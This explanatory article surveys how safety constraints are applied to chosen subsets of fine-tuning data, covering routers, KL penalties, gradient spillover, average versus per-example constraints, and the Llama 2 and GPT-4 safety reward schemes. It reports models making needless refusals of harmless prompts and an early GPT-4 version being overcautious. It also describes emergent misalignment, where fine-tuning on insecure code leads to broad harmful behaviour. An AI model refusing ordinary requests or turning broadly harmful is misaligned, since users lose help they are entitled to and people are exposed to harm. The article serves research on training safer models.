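# Applying safety constraints only to the training data judged relevant

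## What does it mean to constrain a model on only part of its training data?

Fine-tuning takes a neural network already trained on a large, general body of data and trains it further on a smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose. A company might fine-tune a language model on its customer-service transcripts, and a developer might fine-tune one on questions with example answers so that it behaves like an assistant. Usually they also want the model to meet a requirement beyond the task, such as still refusing to help build a bomb, or keeping its earlier good behaviour while it learns tax law. Such a requirement is called a *constraint*, and training adds a penalty if the model's behaviour violates it.

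Many training methods apply a safety constraint to only some of the training examples. Those examples are the constraint's *scope*, and the *router* is whatever selects them, which may be a label in the dataset, a classifier or a risk score. A router can leave out a relevant example (a *missed example*) or include an irrelevant one (a *false alarm*). Even a router that made neither mistake would determine only which examples the constraint applies to, not how the trained model behaves on those inputs or any others.

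### One loss with a switch in it

Training lowers the *loss*, which measures how wrong the model's output is on an example. For a language model, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the desired answer, so it is near zero when that probability is high and large when it is low. The model computes its output using millions or billions of adjustable numbers, its *parameters*. The *gradient* of the loss lists how fast the loss would rise if each parameter increased slightly. Gradient descent repeatedly multiplies the gradient by a small number, the *learning rate*, and subtracts the result from the parameters.

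A constraint with a limited scope then fits into one formula:

$$L(\theta)=\sum_i\Big[\,\ell_{\text{task}}(x_i,y_i;\theta)\;+\;r_i\,\lambda\,\ell_{\text{con}}(x_i,y_i;\theta)\Big]$$

Here $x_i$ is the input of example $i$, $y_i$ is the desired output and $\theta$ is the parameters. The task loss measures how badly the model does the task, the constraint loss measures how badly it violates the requirement, and $\lambda$ sets how much the requirement counts. The router's output $r_i$ is 1 for an example in scope, 0 for one out of scope, or a value in between if the router gives degrees. Actual methods vary this form, and they differ most in what $r$ turns on or off.

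The relevance judgment can control a penalty, commonly one that keeps the model close to a *reference model*, a fixed copy, usually of a model that has already had safety training. The *KL penalty* (after Kullback and Leibler) grows as the trained model's output probabilities move away from those of the reference. Suppose the reference begins its reply to some prompt with a refusal 90% of the time and with an answer 10% of the time. The penalty is zero if the trained model has the same probabilities, 0.04 if they are 80% and 20%, and 0.51 if they are evenly split. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) ties this penalty to a *guardrail model*, a separate classifier that judges whether a prompt or response is unsafe. The guardrail model reads each training response piece by piece and gives a probability that the text so far is safe. If $r$ is one minus that probability,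 the loss on each piece is $(1-r)$ times the task loss plus $r\lambda$ times the KL penalty. A response that starts with harmless chemistry and later becomes dangerous therefore gets ordinary training at the start and is pulled toward the reference model later on. Unlike in the general formula, the task loss shrinks as the penalty grows, which makes sense because the model should not learn the dangerous part.

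The relevance judgement can also determine which rule applies to each prompt, so that every prompt has one. In *Every Sample Counts*, Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) require the probability of a refusal to stay above one threshold on prompts labelled unsafe and below another on prompts labelled safe. Reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that earn a high score, can similarly use a safety reward on some prompts and a reward for correct answers on others.

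The router can instead change the training target and leave the loss unchanged. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, reproduced a well-known recipe of this sort, Safety-Tuned LLaMAs. They mixed 20,000 ordinary instructions and answers with 1,000 toxic prompts, each paired with a polite refusal, and trained on all of them with the usual loss. The constraint appears only in the target responses $y_i$ for the toxic prompts, which make up one in 21 examples.

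The last option is to choose which parameters each example may update. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced masks that, for each example, block some entries of the gradient and let the others through. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this to remove a topic from a model. Text labelled as belonging to the topic, the *forget set*, updates only a block of parameters set aside for it. Text labelled as worth keeping, the *retain set*, trains the model with that block turned off, and text with no confident label updates all the parameters. After training, the developer sets the block to zero. *Leakage* is the share of information from unlabelled text on the topic that ends up in the other parameters, where zeroing the block does not remove it.

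### Why developers limit the scope

Some constraints have to be limited to part of the data. For example, a rule to refuse, applied to every prompt, produces a model that refuses everything. A KL penalty, however, can be applied to all the data, as Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) did in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. Their loss is the general formula with $r$ fixed at 1 and the original model as the reference. To test how the penalty affects learning, they built a set of algebra exercises in which the operators change meaning, so that a plus sign might stand for multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from about zero to between 30% and 38% on the three altered levels. With the penalty, accuracy stayed at zero or 1%, apparently because the correct answers were too far from the reference model's outputs.

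But the KL penalty did not hurt performance on every task. On exercises with the usual operators, the penalised model did no worse than the others. On questions in Faroese, a language with some 70,000 speakers, it scored 44.6% against 41.6% for plain fine-tuning, and the advantage held up in repeated runs. So a blanket KL penalty seems to hurt most where the new task conflicts with what the model learned before, and the researchers leave open how often real tasks do that.

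Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Tax* that safety training can also weaken a model's existing skills. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model, already trained in long reasoning, for five passes over 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals, with no ordinary examples mixed in. Harmful answers fell from 60.4% to 0.8%, but average accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science fell from 63.4% to 32.5%, below the 40.8% that the base model scored before reasoning training. Part of this loss probably comes from teaching the model to think briefly, because the refusals came with a fixed, very short train of thought. With refusals that followed long reasoning, accuracy fell only to 56.3%, but the model still gave harmful answers to 30.8% of the test questions. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax on reasoning as the drop in expected reasoning performance from before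 safety training to after it.

Refusal training has a further cost in needless refusals, where the model turns away harmless requests that merely sound bad.

Developers may also lack curated safe data or accurate labels. The typical customer in *Shape it Up!* means well and uploads data containing under 5% harmful examples. The provider protecting the model may have no curated set of safe examples to mix in, because such sets are expensive, hard to tune and tend to cause needless refusals themselves. Labels are expensive at the scale of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, so developers use cheap classifiers instead. Shilov and colleagues cite one for hazardous biology that catches 98% of the relevant documents, but its precision is 44%, so more than half of the documents it flags are false alarms. Filtering with it removes over 8% of the training data.

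### Why scope in the data is not scope in behaviour

All examples train the same parameters. When an example in scope moves them, the output moves on every input that depends on them, in scope or not. The size of the effect follows from two lines of calculus, which Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, made into a method for finding out which training examples shaped a given prediction. One step of gradient descent on example $x$, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the parameters by $-\eta\nabla\ell(x)$. For a small step, the loss on some other example $x'$ changes by its own gradient times that movement:

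$$\Delta\ell(x')\;\approx\;-\eta\,\nabla\ell(x')\cdot\nabla\ell(x)$$

The dot denotes the inner product, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two gradients. If it is positive, learning $x$ also improves the model's performance on $x'$, and if it is negative, learning $x$ worsens it. Riemer, Cases and colleagues call these cases transfer and interference, respectively, in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (2018). They study continual learning, in which a model learns tasks one after another and tends to forget the earlier ones.

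With a router, the constraint on $x$ adds $r(x)\,\lambda\,\nabla\ell_{\text{con}}(x)$ to the gradient, so it changes the loss on $x'$ by about $-\eta\,r(x)\,\lambda\,\nabla\ell(x')\cdot\nabla\ell_{\text{con}}(x)$. This change doesn't depend on $r(x')$, the router's decision on $x'$. Setting $r(x')=0$ therefore removes the constraint on $x'$ but doesn't stop constraints on other inputs from affecting the model's behaviour on $x'$. *Spillover* is a change in behaviour on out-of-scope inputs caused by training on in-scope ones, or the reverse.

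A model with two parameters, both starting at zero, illustrates this numerically. The model adds the first parameter if the prompt contains the word "kill" and the second if the prompt is about hurting a person. It then turns the sum $s$ into a probability of refusing, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, which is initially one half for every prompt. The only example in scope is "How do I kill my neighbour?", with a refusal as the target, and the learning rate is 0.4. The harmless prompt for comparison, taken from Lu and colleagues, is about killing a Python process, which means stopping a running program.

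The gradient on the neighbour prompt is $(-0.5,-0.5)$. On the Python prompt, where the desired output is an answer, it is $(0.5,\,0)$. Their inner product is $-0.25$, so one step on the neighbour prompt should raise the loss on the Python prompt by $0.4\times0.25=0.1$. The actual rise is 0.105. The table adds two more prompts that were never in the training data.

| Prompt | Desired output | Predicted change in loss | Actual change | Chance of refusal after the step |
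|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I kill my neighbour? (trained on) | refusal | −0.200 | −0.180 | 59.9% |
| How do I kill a Python process? | answer | +0.100 | +0.105 | 55.0% |
| How do I hurt my neighbour? | refusal | −0.100 | −0.095 | 55.0% |
| How does a hurricane form? | answer | 0 | 0 | 50.0% |

The Python prompt and the prompt about hurting a neighbour each share one parameter with the training example, and the model becomes five percentage points more likely to refuse each of them. That change is desirable only for the prompt about hurting a neighbour. Training on a harmless prompt can also weaken refusals of harmful ones. If the next step trains the model to answer the Python question, the chance of refusing it falls back to 49.5%, but the chance of refusing the request to kill a neighbour also drops from 59.9% to 54.5%, which undoes more than half of the increase gained from the safety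 training.

Real networks behave enough like this for the formula to be useful. Garima and colleagues compared predicted and actual changes in loss at each step on a 240,000-parameter network that reads handwritten digits, and found a correlation of 0.978. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a doctoral thesis, shows the same kind of network taking one deliberately large training step on a picture of a 4. After that step, the network gives more probability to "4" when shown a 9, which looks rather similar, but its output hardly changes when shown a 0.

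Nobody can compute the full comparison for a language model with billions of parameters, so Lu and colleagues approximated it for the first word of the reply, using 25 toxic prompts, 25 harmless ones with toxic wording and 25 ordinary ones. The similarity between the toxic prompts and their harmless look-alikes was high at the start of refusal training and stayed high throughout. Even a question about how hurricanes form, untouched in the toy model, reached a refusal probability of about 10% in the early and middle part of training. These results don't prove that the similarity causes needless refusals, but a second experiment gives better evidence. The researchers first trained the model to represent toxic prompts and look-alikes differently, then ran the same refusal training. Needless refusals fell, while most of the safety gain remained. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) similarly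 finds that refusal training ties refusal to harmless cues in the wording of harmful prompts, as happens with "kill" in the toy model.

The formula covers one small step of plain gradient descent, whereas real training takes thousands of steps, often with other optimisers that need a modified version. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) gives some reason to trust the formula beyond a single step. In the fine-tuning runs it examines, the table of similarities between examples changed in size but kept almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 between the start and later stages. If that holds generally, a developer could predict before training which inputs a constraint will affect, though not how strongly.

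A developer cannot tell which training data is relevant to a safety constraint just by reading it. *Emergent misalignment* is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on harmful examples from one narrow domain, such as computer code with hidden security holes. It is called *conditional misalignment* when the harm appears only if a prompt contains cues resembling part of the training data. Insecure code and advice to rob a bank share almost no wording, but in *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) found that their gradients are related. In one fine-tuned model, the gradient of an insecure piece of code was closer to those of the model's harmful answers than the gradient of a matched secure piece was in about 87 of 100 random pairs. In a second model, this was true of only 60 of 100 pairs, where chance would give 50, so the link is sometimes weak.

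### Two opposite hopes

Developers who limit a constraint's scope are usually counting on spillover or counting on its absence, and it matters which.

Developers rely on generalization when they train a model to refuse harmful requests and to be honest. Nobody can write down every harmful request, so a developer trains on, say, a thousand and hopes the model will refuse the rest. Lu and colleagues report that, in earlier work, a training mix with about 5% refusals was often enough for a model to reply safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. Honesty depends even more on generalization, because a developer can reward it only on questions whose answers someone can check, but wants it most on questions nobody can check. If the model does generalize, a missed example does little harm, because the model learns the same behaviour from similar examples.

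When a developer teaches a model a risky skill or removes a topic from it, any effect beyond that skill or topic counts as a failure. A security firm, for example, may want a model that writes attack code for authorised tests and is otherwise unchanged. One of Kaczér and colleagues' criteria for a good defence is that it should let a customer teach a model a narrow bad habit without changing the model's general conduct. Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia and wanted to keep everything else, including the related subjects of medicine and chemistry.

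Both hopes depend on the same inner products, so they are hard to satisfy together. Riemer and colleagues point out that the potential for both transfer and interference is greatest where examples share the most parameters. Giving the constrained data their own parameters protects the rest of the model but also prevents it from benefiting from what is learned from those data. The amount of sharing can also vary across a model. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) traces emergent misalignment in part to a sparse set of parameters shared by different harmful domains. Removing the parameters identified from one domain before fine-tuning on another reduced the broad harm that resulted. Refusal plausibly depends on the same shared parameters, though that experiment did not test this. If it does, the overlap that lets a thousand refusal examples cover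 most harmful requests would also let the effects of training on one kind of harm spread to the others.

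## Must the constraint hold on average or on every relevant example?

Suppose a router has judged 1,000 unsafe prompts relevant, and the developer wants the model to refuse them at least 95% of the time. After training, the model always refuses 940 of them but refuses the other 60 only 20% of the time. The average refusal rate is (940 × 100% + 60 × 20%) / 1,000 = 95.2%. The model meets the requirement if it applies to the average, but fails if it applies to each prompt, because those 60 prompts get a harmful answer four times out of five.

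Written as an optimisation problem, the developer wants

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{task}}}\big[\ell_{\text{task}}\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \ell_{\text{con}}\le\varepsilon\ \text{ on } D_{\text{scope}}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, $D_{\text{task}}$ is the data for the task, $D_{\text{scope}}$ is the data the router selected, and $\varepsilon$ is the highest constraint loss the developer accepts. The formula does not specify whether the limit applies to the average over $D_{\text{scope}}$, to every example in it, or to all but a small share.

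### From a fixed weight to a multiplier

The loss in the previous section put a weight $\lambda$ on the constraint but set no limit. A weight sets how much task performance the model may trade for compliance and only indirectly determines the level of compliance it reaches, as Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position*. In one of their examples, at least half of a network's parameters had to be zero, and finding a suitable weight took seven complete training runs. Lowering the weight also relaxes the requirement, but it can look like routine tuning.

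Sometimes no penalty weight gives the same solution as a hard limit. For example, minimising $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, with the limit $\sin x\le 0.5$, gives $x=\pi/6$. If a penalty $c\sin x$ is added to $\cos x$ in place of the limit, the minimum is at $\pi/2$ for any $c$ below 1, which breaks the limit, and at 0 for any $c$ above 1, where $\cos x$ is at its largest. No value of $c$ puts a minimum at $\pi/6$.

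The usual remedy is to let training adjust the weight, which is then called a *Lagrange multiplier*. After each step, the algorithm multiplies the constraint loss minus $\varepsilon$ by a small step size and adds the result to $\lambda$, which it keeps at or above zero. The multiplier therefore rises while the constraint loss is above $\varepsilon$ and falls toward zero while it is below. A fixed penalty is the special case in which the step size is zero.

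The constraint can have one multiplier for the average or one for each example. The table shows five versions of the constraint applied to the 1,000 prompts.

| Version | Requirement | Weight on the constraint | Result for the 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | None, but refusing less costs more | One, chosen in advance | No pass or fail |
| Average | Mean refusal rate of at least 95% | One, adjusted in training | Pass |
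| Pointwise | At least 95% on every prompt | One per prompt | Fail on 60 prompts |
| Relaxed pointwise | At least 95% on every prompt, less an allowance that adds to the loss | One per prompt | Pass only if the 60 prompts get allowances of 75 percentage points |
| Chance | No more than 5% of prompts below 95% | Depends on the method | Fail, because 6% are below |

### What an average lets through

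Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses an average constraint. It is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback in which one model scores a response's helpfulness and another scores its harmfulness, called its *cost*. Training maximises average helpfulness while keeping average cost below a limit. With the 1,000 prompts above, a method like this would stop training the model to refuse more often, because 95.2% is already above the required minimum.

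When a constraint applies only to the average, very safe responses can offset unsafe ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. If any cost above zero counts as unsafe, two responses with costs of −10 and +5 have a safe average of −2.5, even though the second is unsafe. The same effect appeared in Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter chat model. Safe RLHF lowered its average cost to −12.5, far below the limit of zero, but 9.4% of its outputs were still unsafe.

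The remedy is to set every negative cost to zero before averaging, so that very safe responses cannot offset unsafe ones. For the 1,000 prompts, the average shortfall calculated this way is 60 × 0.75 / 1,000 = 0.045, and it reaches zero only when every prompt reaches 95%. Training with this change cut the unsafe share to 3.9% and made the model more helpful, whereas Safe RLHF had made it less helpful. The safety figures come from the same cost model that guided the training. GPT-4 rated 72.0% of the outputs safe, against 51.2% for Safe RLHF, so the advantage remained, but both models looked much less safe.

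A developer could instead set a stricter limit on the average. But to guarantee a 95% refusal rate on each of 1,000 prompts, the average would have to be at least 99.995%, because a single prompt at 95% lowers it by only 0.005 percentage points. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a probabilistic guarantee that the trained model meets the limit on the average, but the guarantee doesn't cover individual prompts.

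Another approach, from *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), compares the whole range of costs. It sorts the costs of the trained model and of a reference model from lowest to highest and compares them rank by rank. Training must make the total improvement large enough, and a developer can give the worst ranks more weight. But the total ignores ranks where the trained model does worse, so a large gain in the middle ranks could satisfy the constraint even if the highest costs rise. The ranks also aren't tied to particular prompts, so one prompt can get worse if another improves.

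### One multiplier for each example

Hounie and colleagues start with a helpful but unsafe model and use it as the reference. The task loss is the KL divergence from this reference on ordinary instructions. The constraints are the previous section's two thresholds on the probability of a stock refusal, a floor for each unsafe prompt and a ceiling for each safe one. For numerical stability, the limits apply to the refusal's average log probability per token (a word or part of one).

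Let $v_i$ be the amount by which example $i$ violates its limit, which is negative if there is room to spare. Each example has its own multiplier $\lambda_i$, and training minimises an *augmented Lagrangian*:

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\ell_{\text{task},i}+\alpha\Big(v_i+\frac{\lambda_i}{2\alpha}\Big)_+^2-\frac{\lambda_i^2}{4\alpha}\Big]$$

The subscript $+$ means that a negative value becomes zero, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. An ordinary Lagrangian would add $\lambda_iv_i$ in place of the last two terms. This Lagrangian can fail in neural networks for the same reason the penalty fails in the cosine problem, where even the correct multiplier gives the wrong answer. The squared term adds curvature, so the minimum can lie at the limit.

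In the gradient of this loss, the gradient of each example's constraint has weight $\max(0,\ \lambda_i+2\alpha v_i)$, which replaces $r_i\lambda$ in the general formula. For each batch, the algorithm first updates the examples' multipliers and then takes one step on the model's parameters. It changes $\lambda_i$ by a small multiple of $v_i$, unless the example satisfies its constraint by enough to make its weight zero, in which case it shrinks $\lambda_i$ towards zero.

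Measured in refusal probability, each of the 60 badly handled prompts has $v_i=0.95-0.20=0.75$. With $\alpha=1$ and a multiplier that starts at zero, the weight is 1.5. If the model doesn't improve on one of these prompts during ten updates with a step size of 0.1, $\lambda_i$ reaches 0.75 and the weight reaches 2.25. For the other 940 prompts, $v_i=-0.05$ and the weight is zero, so the constraint acts only on the 60 badly handled prompts.

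That pressure can do harm if a label or score is wrong. If the router puts a harmless prompt in scope by mistake, the prompt's weight will keep growing until the model refuses it, whereas under an average constraint the model could keep answering it. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) shows how a score can be wrong, using an example with five responses in which Safe RLHF's method of training the cost model rates a safe response as unsafe because it is slightly worse than another safe one.

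Hounie and colleagues therefore add a learned relaxation, meant for outliers and for limits that conflict with the task. It raises the limit for example $i$ from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon+u_i$ and adds $\beta u_i^2$ to the loss, averaged over the examples. Training does not have to search for $u_i$, because the best value has a formula:

$$u_i=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}\Big(v_i+\frac{\lambda_i}{2\alpha}\Big)_+$$

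With $\alpha=\beta=1$ and a multiplier of zero, a prompt that falls 0.75 short of its constraint gets an allowance of 0.375. With $\beta=9$ the allowance is 0.075, and as $\beta$ grows further the method approaches the strict pointwise version. The relaxation also adds a term to the update that shrinks $\lambda_i$, so $\lambda_i$ can't grow without limit when an example's constraint is impossible to meet.

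### The refusal experiment

To test the method, Hounie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-7B on 1,000 long instructions and answers, which made it helpful but gave it no safety training. The unsafe prompts came from BeaverTails, a dataset of prompts and responses with human safety labels. They kept only examples that more than two annotators had labeled unanimously, and took 4,200 from each of three categories: violence, financial and property crime, and privacy violations. They held out 600 of these for testing.

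The table gives the share of held-out unsafe prompts that each model refused, judged by whether the reply began with a phrase such as "I cannot". The win rate is how often GPT-5.1 preferred the model's answers to harmless instructions over the starting model's, corrected for length. The last column is the share of responses that a cost model rated harmless on a different dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF-30k.

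| Training | Refusals | Win rate | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.0% | 50.0% | 29.9% |
| Average, loose limit | 39.7% | 49.6% | 56.8% |
| Average, middle limit | 70.0% | 44.2% | 88.0% |
| Average, tight limit | 100.0% | 41.2% | 96.4% |
| Pointwise | 99.8% | 45.0% | 96.6% |
| Relaxed, $\beta=20$ | 73.0% | 46.8% | 76.6% |
| Relaxed, $\beta=10$ | 49.3% | 48.4% | 61.2% |
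| Relaxed, $\beta=5$ | 21.0% | 49.9% | 45.8% |

A tight enough average limit made the model refuse everything, so pointwise constraints were not necessary for safety here. They did make the model more helpful, with a win rate 3.8 points higher at about the same level of safety. They also reduced the worst violations. Among the 5% of test examples with the largest violations, the mean violation fell from 0.31 under an average constraint to 0.09. The relaxed version is harder to recommend because, with $\beta=20$, it beat the middle setting of the average limit on refusals and win rate but produced far fewer harmless responses on the second dataset.

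The researchers say the average constraint has a lower win rate because it moves the model further from the reference model. This is unclear, because one of their tables gives a KL divergence of 5 for the tight average limit and another gives 0.17.

The researchers first trained on PKU-SafeRLHF-30k, which is smaller than BeaverTails. Pointwise constraints changed the probabilities on the training prompts, but results on held-out prompts were almost the same as without the constraints. The researchers switched to BeaverTails, the dataset used in the successful experiment, because this first attempt had failed. Size may not fully explain the difference, since they trained on only about 12,000 BeaverTails prompts, which had cleaner labels and covered only three kinds of harm. Ramirez and colleagues warn more generally that a constraint satisfied on training data may not hold on new data.

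The extra multipliers add almost no overhead. Each is a single number, and the algorithm updates it from losses it already computes. In a separate experiment on ranking search results, one pass over the data took about as long with pointwise constraints as with an average constraint.

### Limiting how often safety degrades

A *chance constraint* limits how many examples may fail. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) use one in *Beyond Average Safety* to protect a model whose fine-tuning data contain harmful examples. They keep a separate dataset of 5,000 prompts with safe responses. The degradation $\Delta_i$ of each example is the increase in the loss on its safe response since fine-tuning began. The constraint allows at most 5% of the examples to have a degradation above 0.1, which corresponds to a fall of about 10% in the probability of the safe response.

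Hounie and colleagues object that a chance constraint treats slight and enormous violations alike. Entesari and Fazlyab train with a version that avoids this. A count of violations gives no useful gradient, so they replace it with a ramp, $\max(0,\ 1+\beta(\Delta_i-0.1))$, which grows with the size of the violation and where $\beta$ now sets the slope. The ramp is at least 1 for every violation, so keeping its average below 0.05 guarantees that at most 5% of the examples violate the threshold.

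With their setting of $\beta=10$, the ramp simplifies to $10\Delta_i$ for examples that got worse and zero for the rest. The constraint therefore requires the average degradation to stay below 0.005, with improvements counted as zero. This is very close to Peng and colleagues' remedy, but it still constrains only an average. If the other 4,999 examples did not degrade, one could degrade by 25, which would make that example's safe response practically impossible.

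A filter enforces the limit at every training step. Let $g$ be the average of the ramp minus 0.05, so that $g\le0$ means the model is within the limit. The algorithm computes the ordinary fine-tuning update from ten task examples, and it computes $g$ and its gradient from ten safety examples. It uses these to predict the value of $g$ after the update. If the predicted value is zero or less, it applies the update unchanged. Otherwise, it subtracts just enough of the gradient of $g$ from the update to bring the predicted value to zero.

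For example, suppose the fine-tuning step would change two parameters by $(3,1)$, the gradient of $g$ is $(1,0)$, and $g=-1$. The predicted value of $g$ after the step is $-1+3=2$, so the filter subtracts $2\times(1,0)$ and the parameters change by $(1,1)$. The second parameter, which doesn't affect safety, changes by the same amount as it would without the filter. The guarantee is exact only for very small steps and exact values of $g$, and estimates from ten examples are noisy.

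Entesari and Fazlyab tested the filter on three models and three tasks, which were classifying the sentiment of a text as positive or negative, sorting news by topic, and solving school mathematics problems. Half of the 1,000 fine-tuning examples were harmful. Each harm figure is the percentage of 700 held-out harmful prompts for which a classifier flagged the response. The three numbers in a cell are for sentiment, news and mathematics, in that order.

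| Model | Harm before fine-tuning | Harm after plain fine-tuning | Harm with the filter | Mathematics accuracy: before / plain / filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 35.0 | 54.6 / 54.5 / 63.7 | 34.0 / 34.0 / 36.0 | 17.0 / 63.3 / 26.7 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 54.6 | 67.0 / 67.2 / 68.1 | 53.9 / 53.6 / 54.8 | 25.0 / 30.0 / 32.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.6 | 91.0 / 91.5 / 89.4 | 77.6 / 78.5 / 79.4 | 17.5 / 35.5 / 26.8 |

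In all nine cases the filter kept harm within about one percentage point of its level before fine-tuning. This reduced accuracy only slightly on the two classification tasks, but on mathematics the 4-billion-parameter model missed most of the improvement it could have made. Other defences had the same trade-off. With SafeGrad, that model reached 54.2% accuracy in mathematics, with harm at 49.5%, while AsFT kept harm at 34.8% but reached only 13.8% accuracy.

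The filter preserves the reference model's safety, which may be poor. The Llama reference gave harmful responses to 78.6% of the test prompts, so a fine-tuned model could meet the constraint and still be dangerous. By this measure, the safety training that produced the references made two of the three models worse. Before that training, the rate of harmful responses was 43.4% for the larger Qwen model and 55.3% for Llama.

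Starting from a safer reference helped less than one might expect. The smaller Qwen model, aligned with a different method, started at 20.4% harm but rose to between 34.7% and 37.8% after filtered fine-tuning, depending on the task. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest that the loss on a fixed set of safe responses does not capture all of the added safety, and that this reference needed a stricter threshold. They propose scoring the model's own responses in future work.

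Each step with the filter takes about twice as long as a step of ordinary fine-tuning (282 milliseconds compared with 137) because the algorithm computes a second gradient. A variant with a multiplier avoids this separate computation, but in one comparison on the mathematics task, its harm was 38.0% and the filter's was 30.3%.

### Prompts outside the scope

All these constraints apply only to the examples in scope. Suppose the router missed another 50 unsafe prompts, and pointwise training worked perfectly, so the model always refuses the 1,000 prompts in scope. If it always answers the other 50, it refuses 95.2% of all 1,050 unsafe prompts, the same rate as in the example at the start. The missed prompts have no floor, and no multiplier that rises when the model answers them, so every measurement of the constraint during training shows full compliance.

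In the method of Hounie and colleagues, a harmful prompt that the router labels safe can end up less protected than with no constraint, because the ceiling on refusals then applies to it and its own multiplier pushes the model to answer. A strict pointwise constraint enforces that mistake more reliably than an average one would.

Entesari and Fazlyab's filter limits the predicted loss on the safety data and does not assess the fine-tuning examples themselves, so a harmful example can change the model freely as long as that loss stays within the limit. The 700 test prompts came from the same dataset as the safety data, so the results show protection for similar requests, but a kind of harm missing from the safety data could still get through. The 5% tolerance also refers to examples in that dataset, and safety could degrade on a much larger share of users' harmful requests.

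## How do developers choose which rules or rewards apply to each example?

Companies that train chat models usually sort prompts into groups before safety training. In some systems, the group determines which model scores a response. In others, it determines which written rules the response must follow.

### Llama 2 and the safety tag

Meta trained the chat models in *Llama 2* (2023) with two *reward models*, networks that learn from human comparisons how to score a response. One scored helpfulness and the other safety, both from 0 to 1. When annotators saw a large difference between two responses, the safety model agreed with their choice in 94.3% of safety comparisons, and the helpfulness model agreed in 89.9%. On helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness model agreed in 80.7% and the safety model in 64.6%. Scoring an ordinary prompt with the safety model therefore reduces accuracy more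 than scoring a safety prompt with the helpfulness model, although the second mistake may do more harm.

For a prompt $p$ and a response $g$, the reward was

$$R_c(g\mid p)=\begin{cases}R_s(g\mid p) & \text{if } p \text{ has a safety tag, or } R_s(g\mid p)<0.15\\[2pt] R_h(g\mid p) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $R_s$ is the safety score and $R_h$ the helpfulness score. The tag marks prompts that might draw an unsafe response. Before using the reward, Meta converted it with the logit function, $\ln\frac{R}{1-R}$, which stretches differences near 0 and 1, and rescaled the result. It then subtracted a KL penalty on every prompt, tagged or not, so the training combined one constraint that had a scope with another that applied everywhere.

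The table shows the formula applied to two prompts, with invented scores. The first, a request for a scam email asking for $10,000, is one of Meta's examples. The second is an untagged question about getting a stain out of a carpet.

| Prompt | Response | $R_s$ | $R_h$ | Reward | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scam email (tagged) | Writes the email | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 (safety) | −2.94 |
| Scam email (tagged) | Refuses | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.95 (safety) | 2.94 |
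| Carpet stain (no tag) | Safe cleaning method | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 (helpfulness) | 0.85 |
| Carpet stain (no tag) | Cleaning mixture that gives off toxic gas | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 (safety) | −2.20 |
| Carpet stain (no tag) | The same mixture, with a safety score that is slightly too high | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 (helpfulness) | 1.39 |

The threshold gives untagged prompts some protection, but in the last row a small error in the safety score gives the dangerous answer the highest reward. Such errors were probably common. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe responses scored that low. If the same held for untagged prompts, 45% of the unsafe responses to them would have been rewarded for helpfulness alone. The model also gets no reward for making a response to an untagged prompt safer once it scores above 0.15.

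Meta selected examples even more narrowly for *context distillation*. It put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before a prompt, collected the model's response, and trained the model to give that response without the instruction. This made answers to ordinary prompts worse and caused needless refusals, so Meta used it only on adversarial prompts, which people write to provoke unsafe output. Even on those prompts, it could turn a good answer into a vague one, so Meta kept the new response only if the safety reward model scored it higher than the original.

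Annotators had also labelled the adversarial prompts by type of risk, and Meta used those labels to write more specific instructions. For example, a request for a silly guide arguing that the moon landing was faked counted as disinformation, and the instruction for that category was to refute the claim, give evidence and suggest further reading. These specific instructions raised safety scores more than the general one did, at least according to Meta's own reward model.

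### Rules that depend on the request

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), training on human preferences left the model brittle on prompts where raters had received unclear instructions, and made an early version overcautious. To correct this, OpenAI added an extra reward on a subset of the prompts. A GPT-4 classifier read the response and a written rubric, then sorted the response into classes such as a refusal in the right style, an evasive refusal, disallowed content or a safe answer. OpenAI rewarded refusals on prompts known to request harmful content and answers on prompts known to be safe, so the same refusal could gain or lose reward depending on the prompt's label.

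OpenAI took the prompts for GPT-4's safety training mainly from users who had consented. Its moderation classifier, GPT-4 and human reviewers sorted the prompts into content categories, and OpenAI wrote several rubrics to cover those categories. It also had models rewrite harmful prompts into harmless ones that were as similar as possible, then rewarded GPT-4 for answering the harmless versions. The finished model responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, but that figure reflects all of OpenAI's safety measures.

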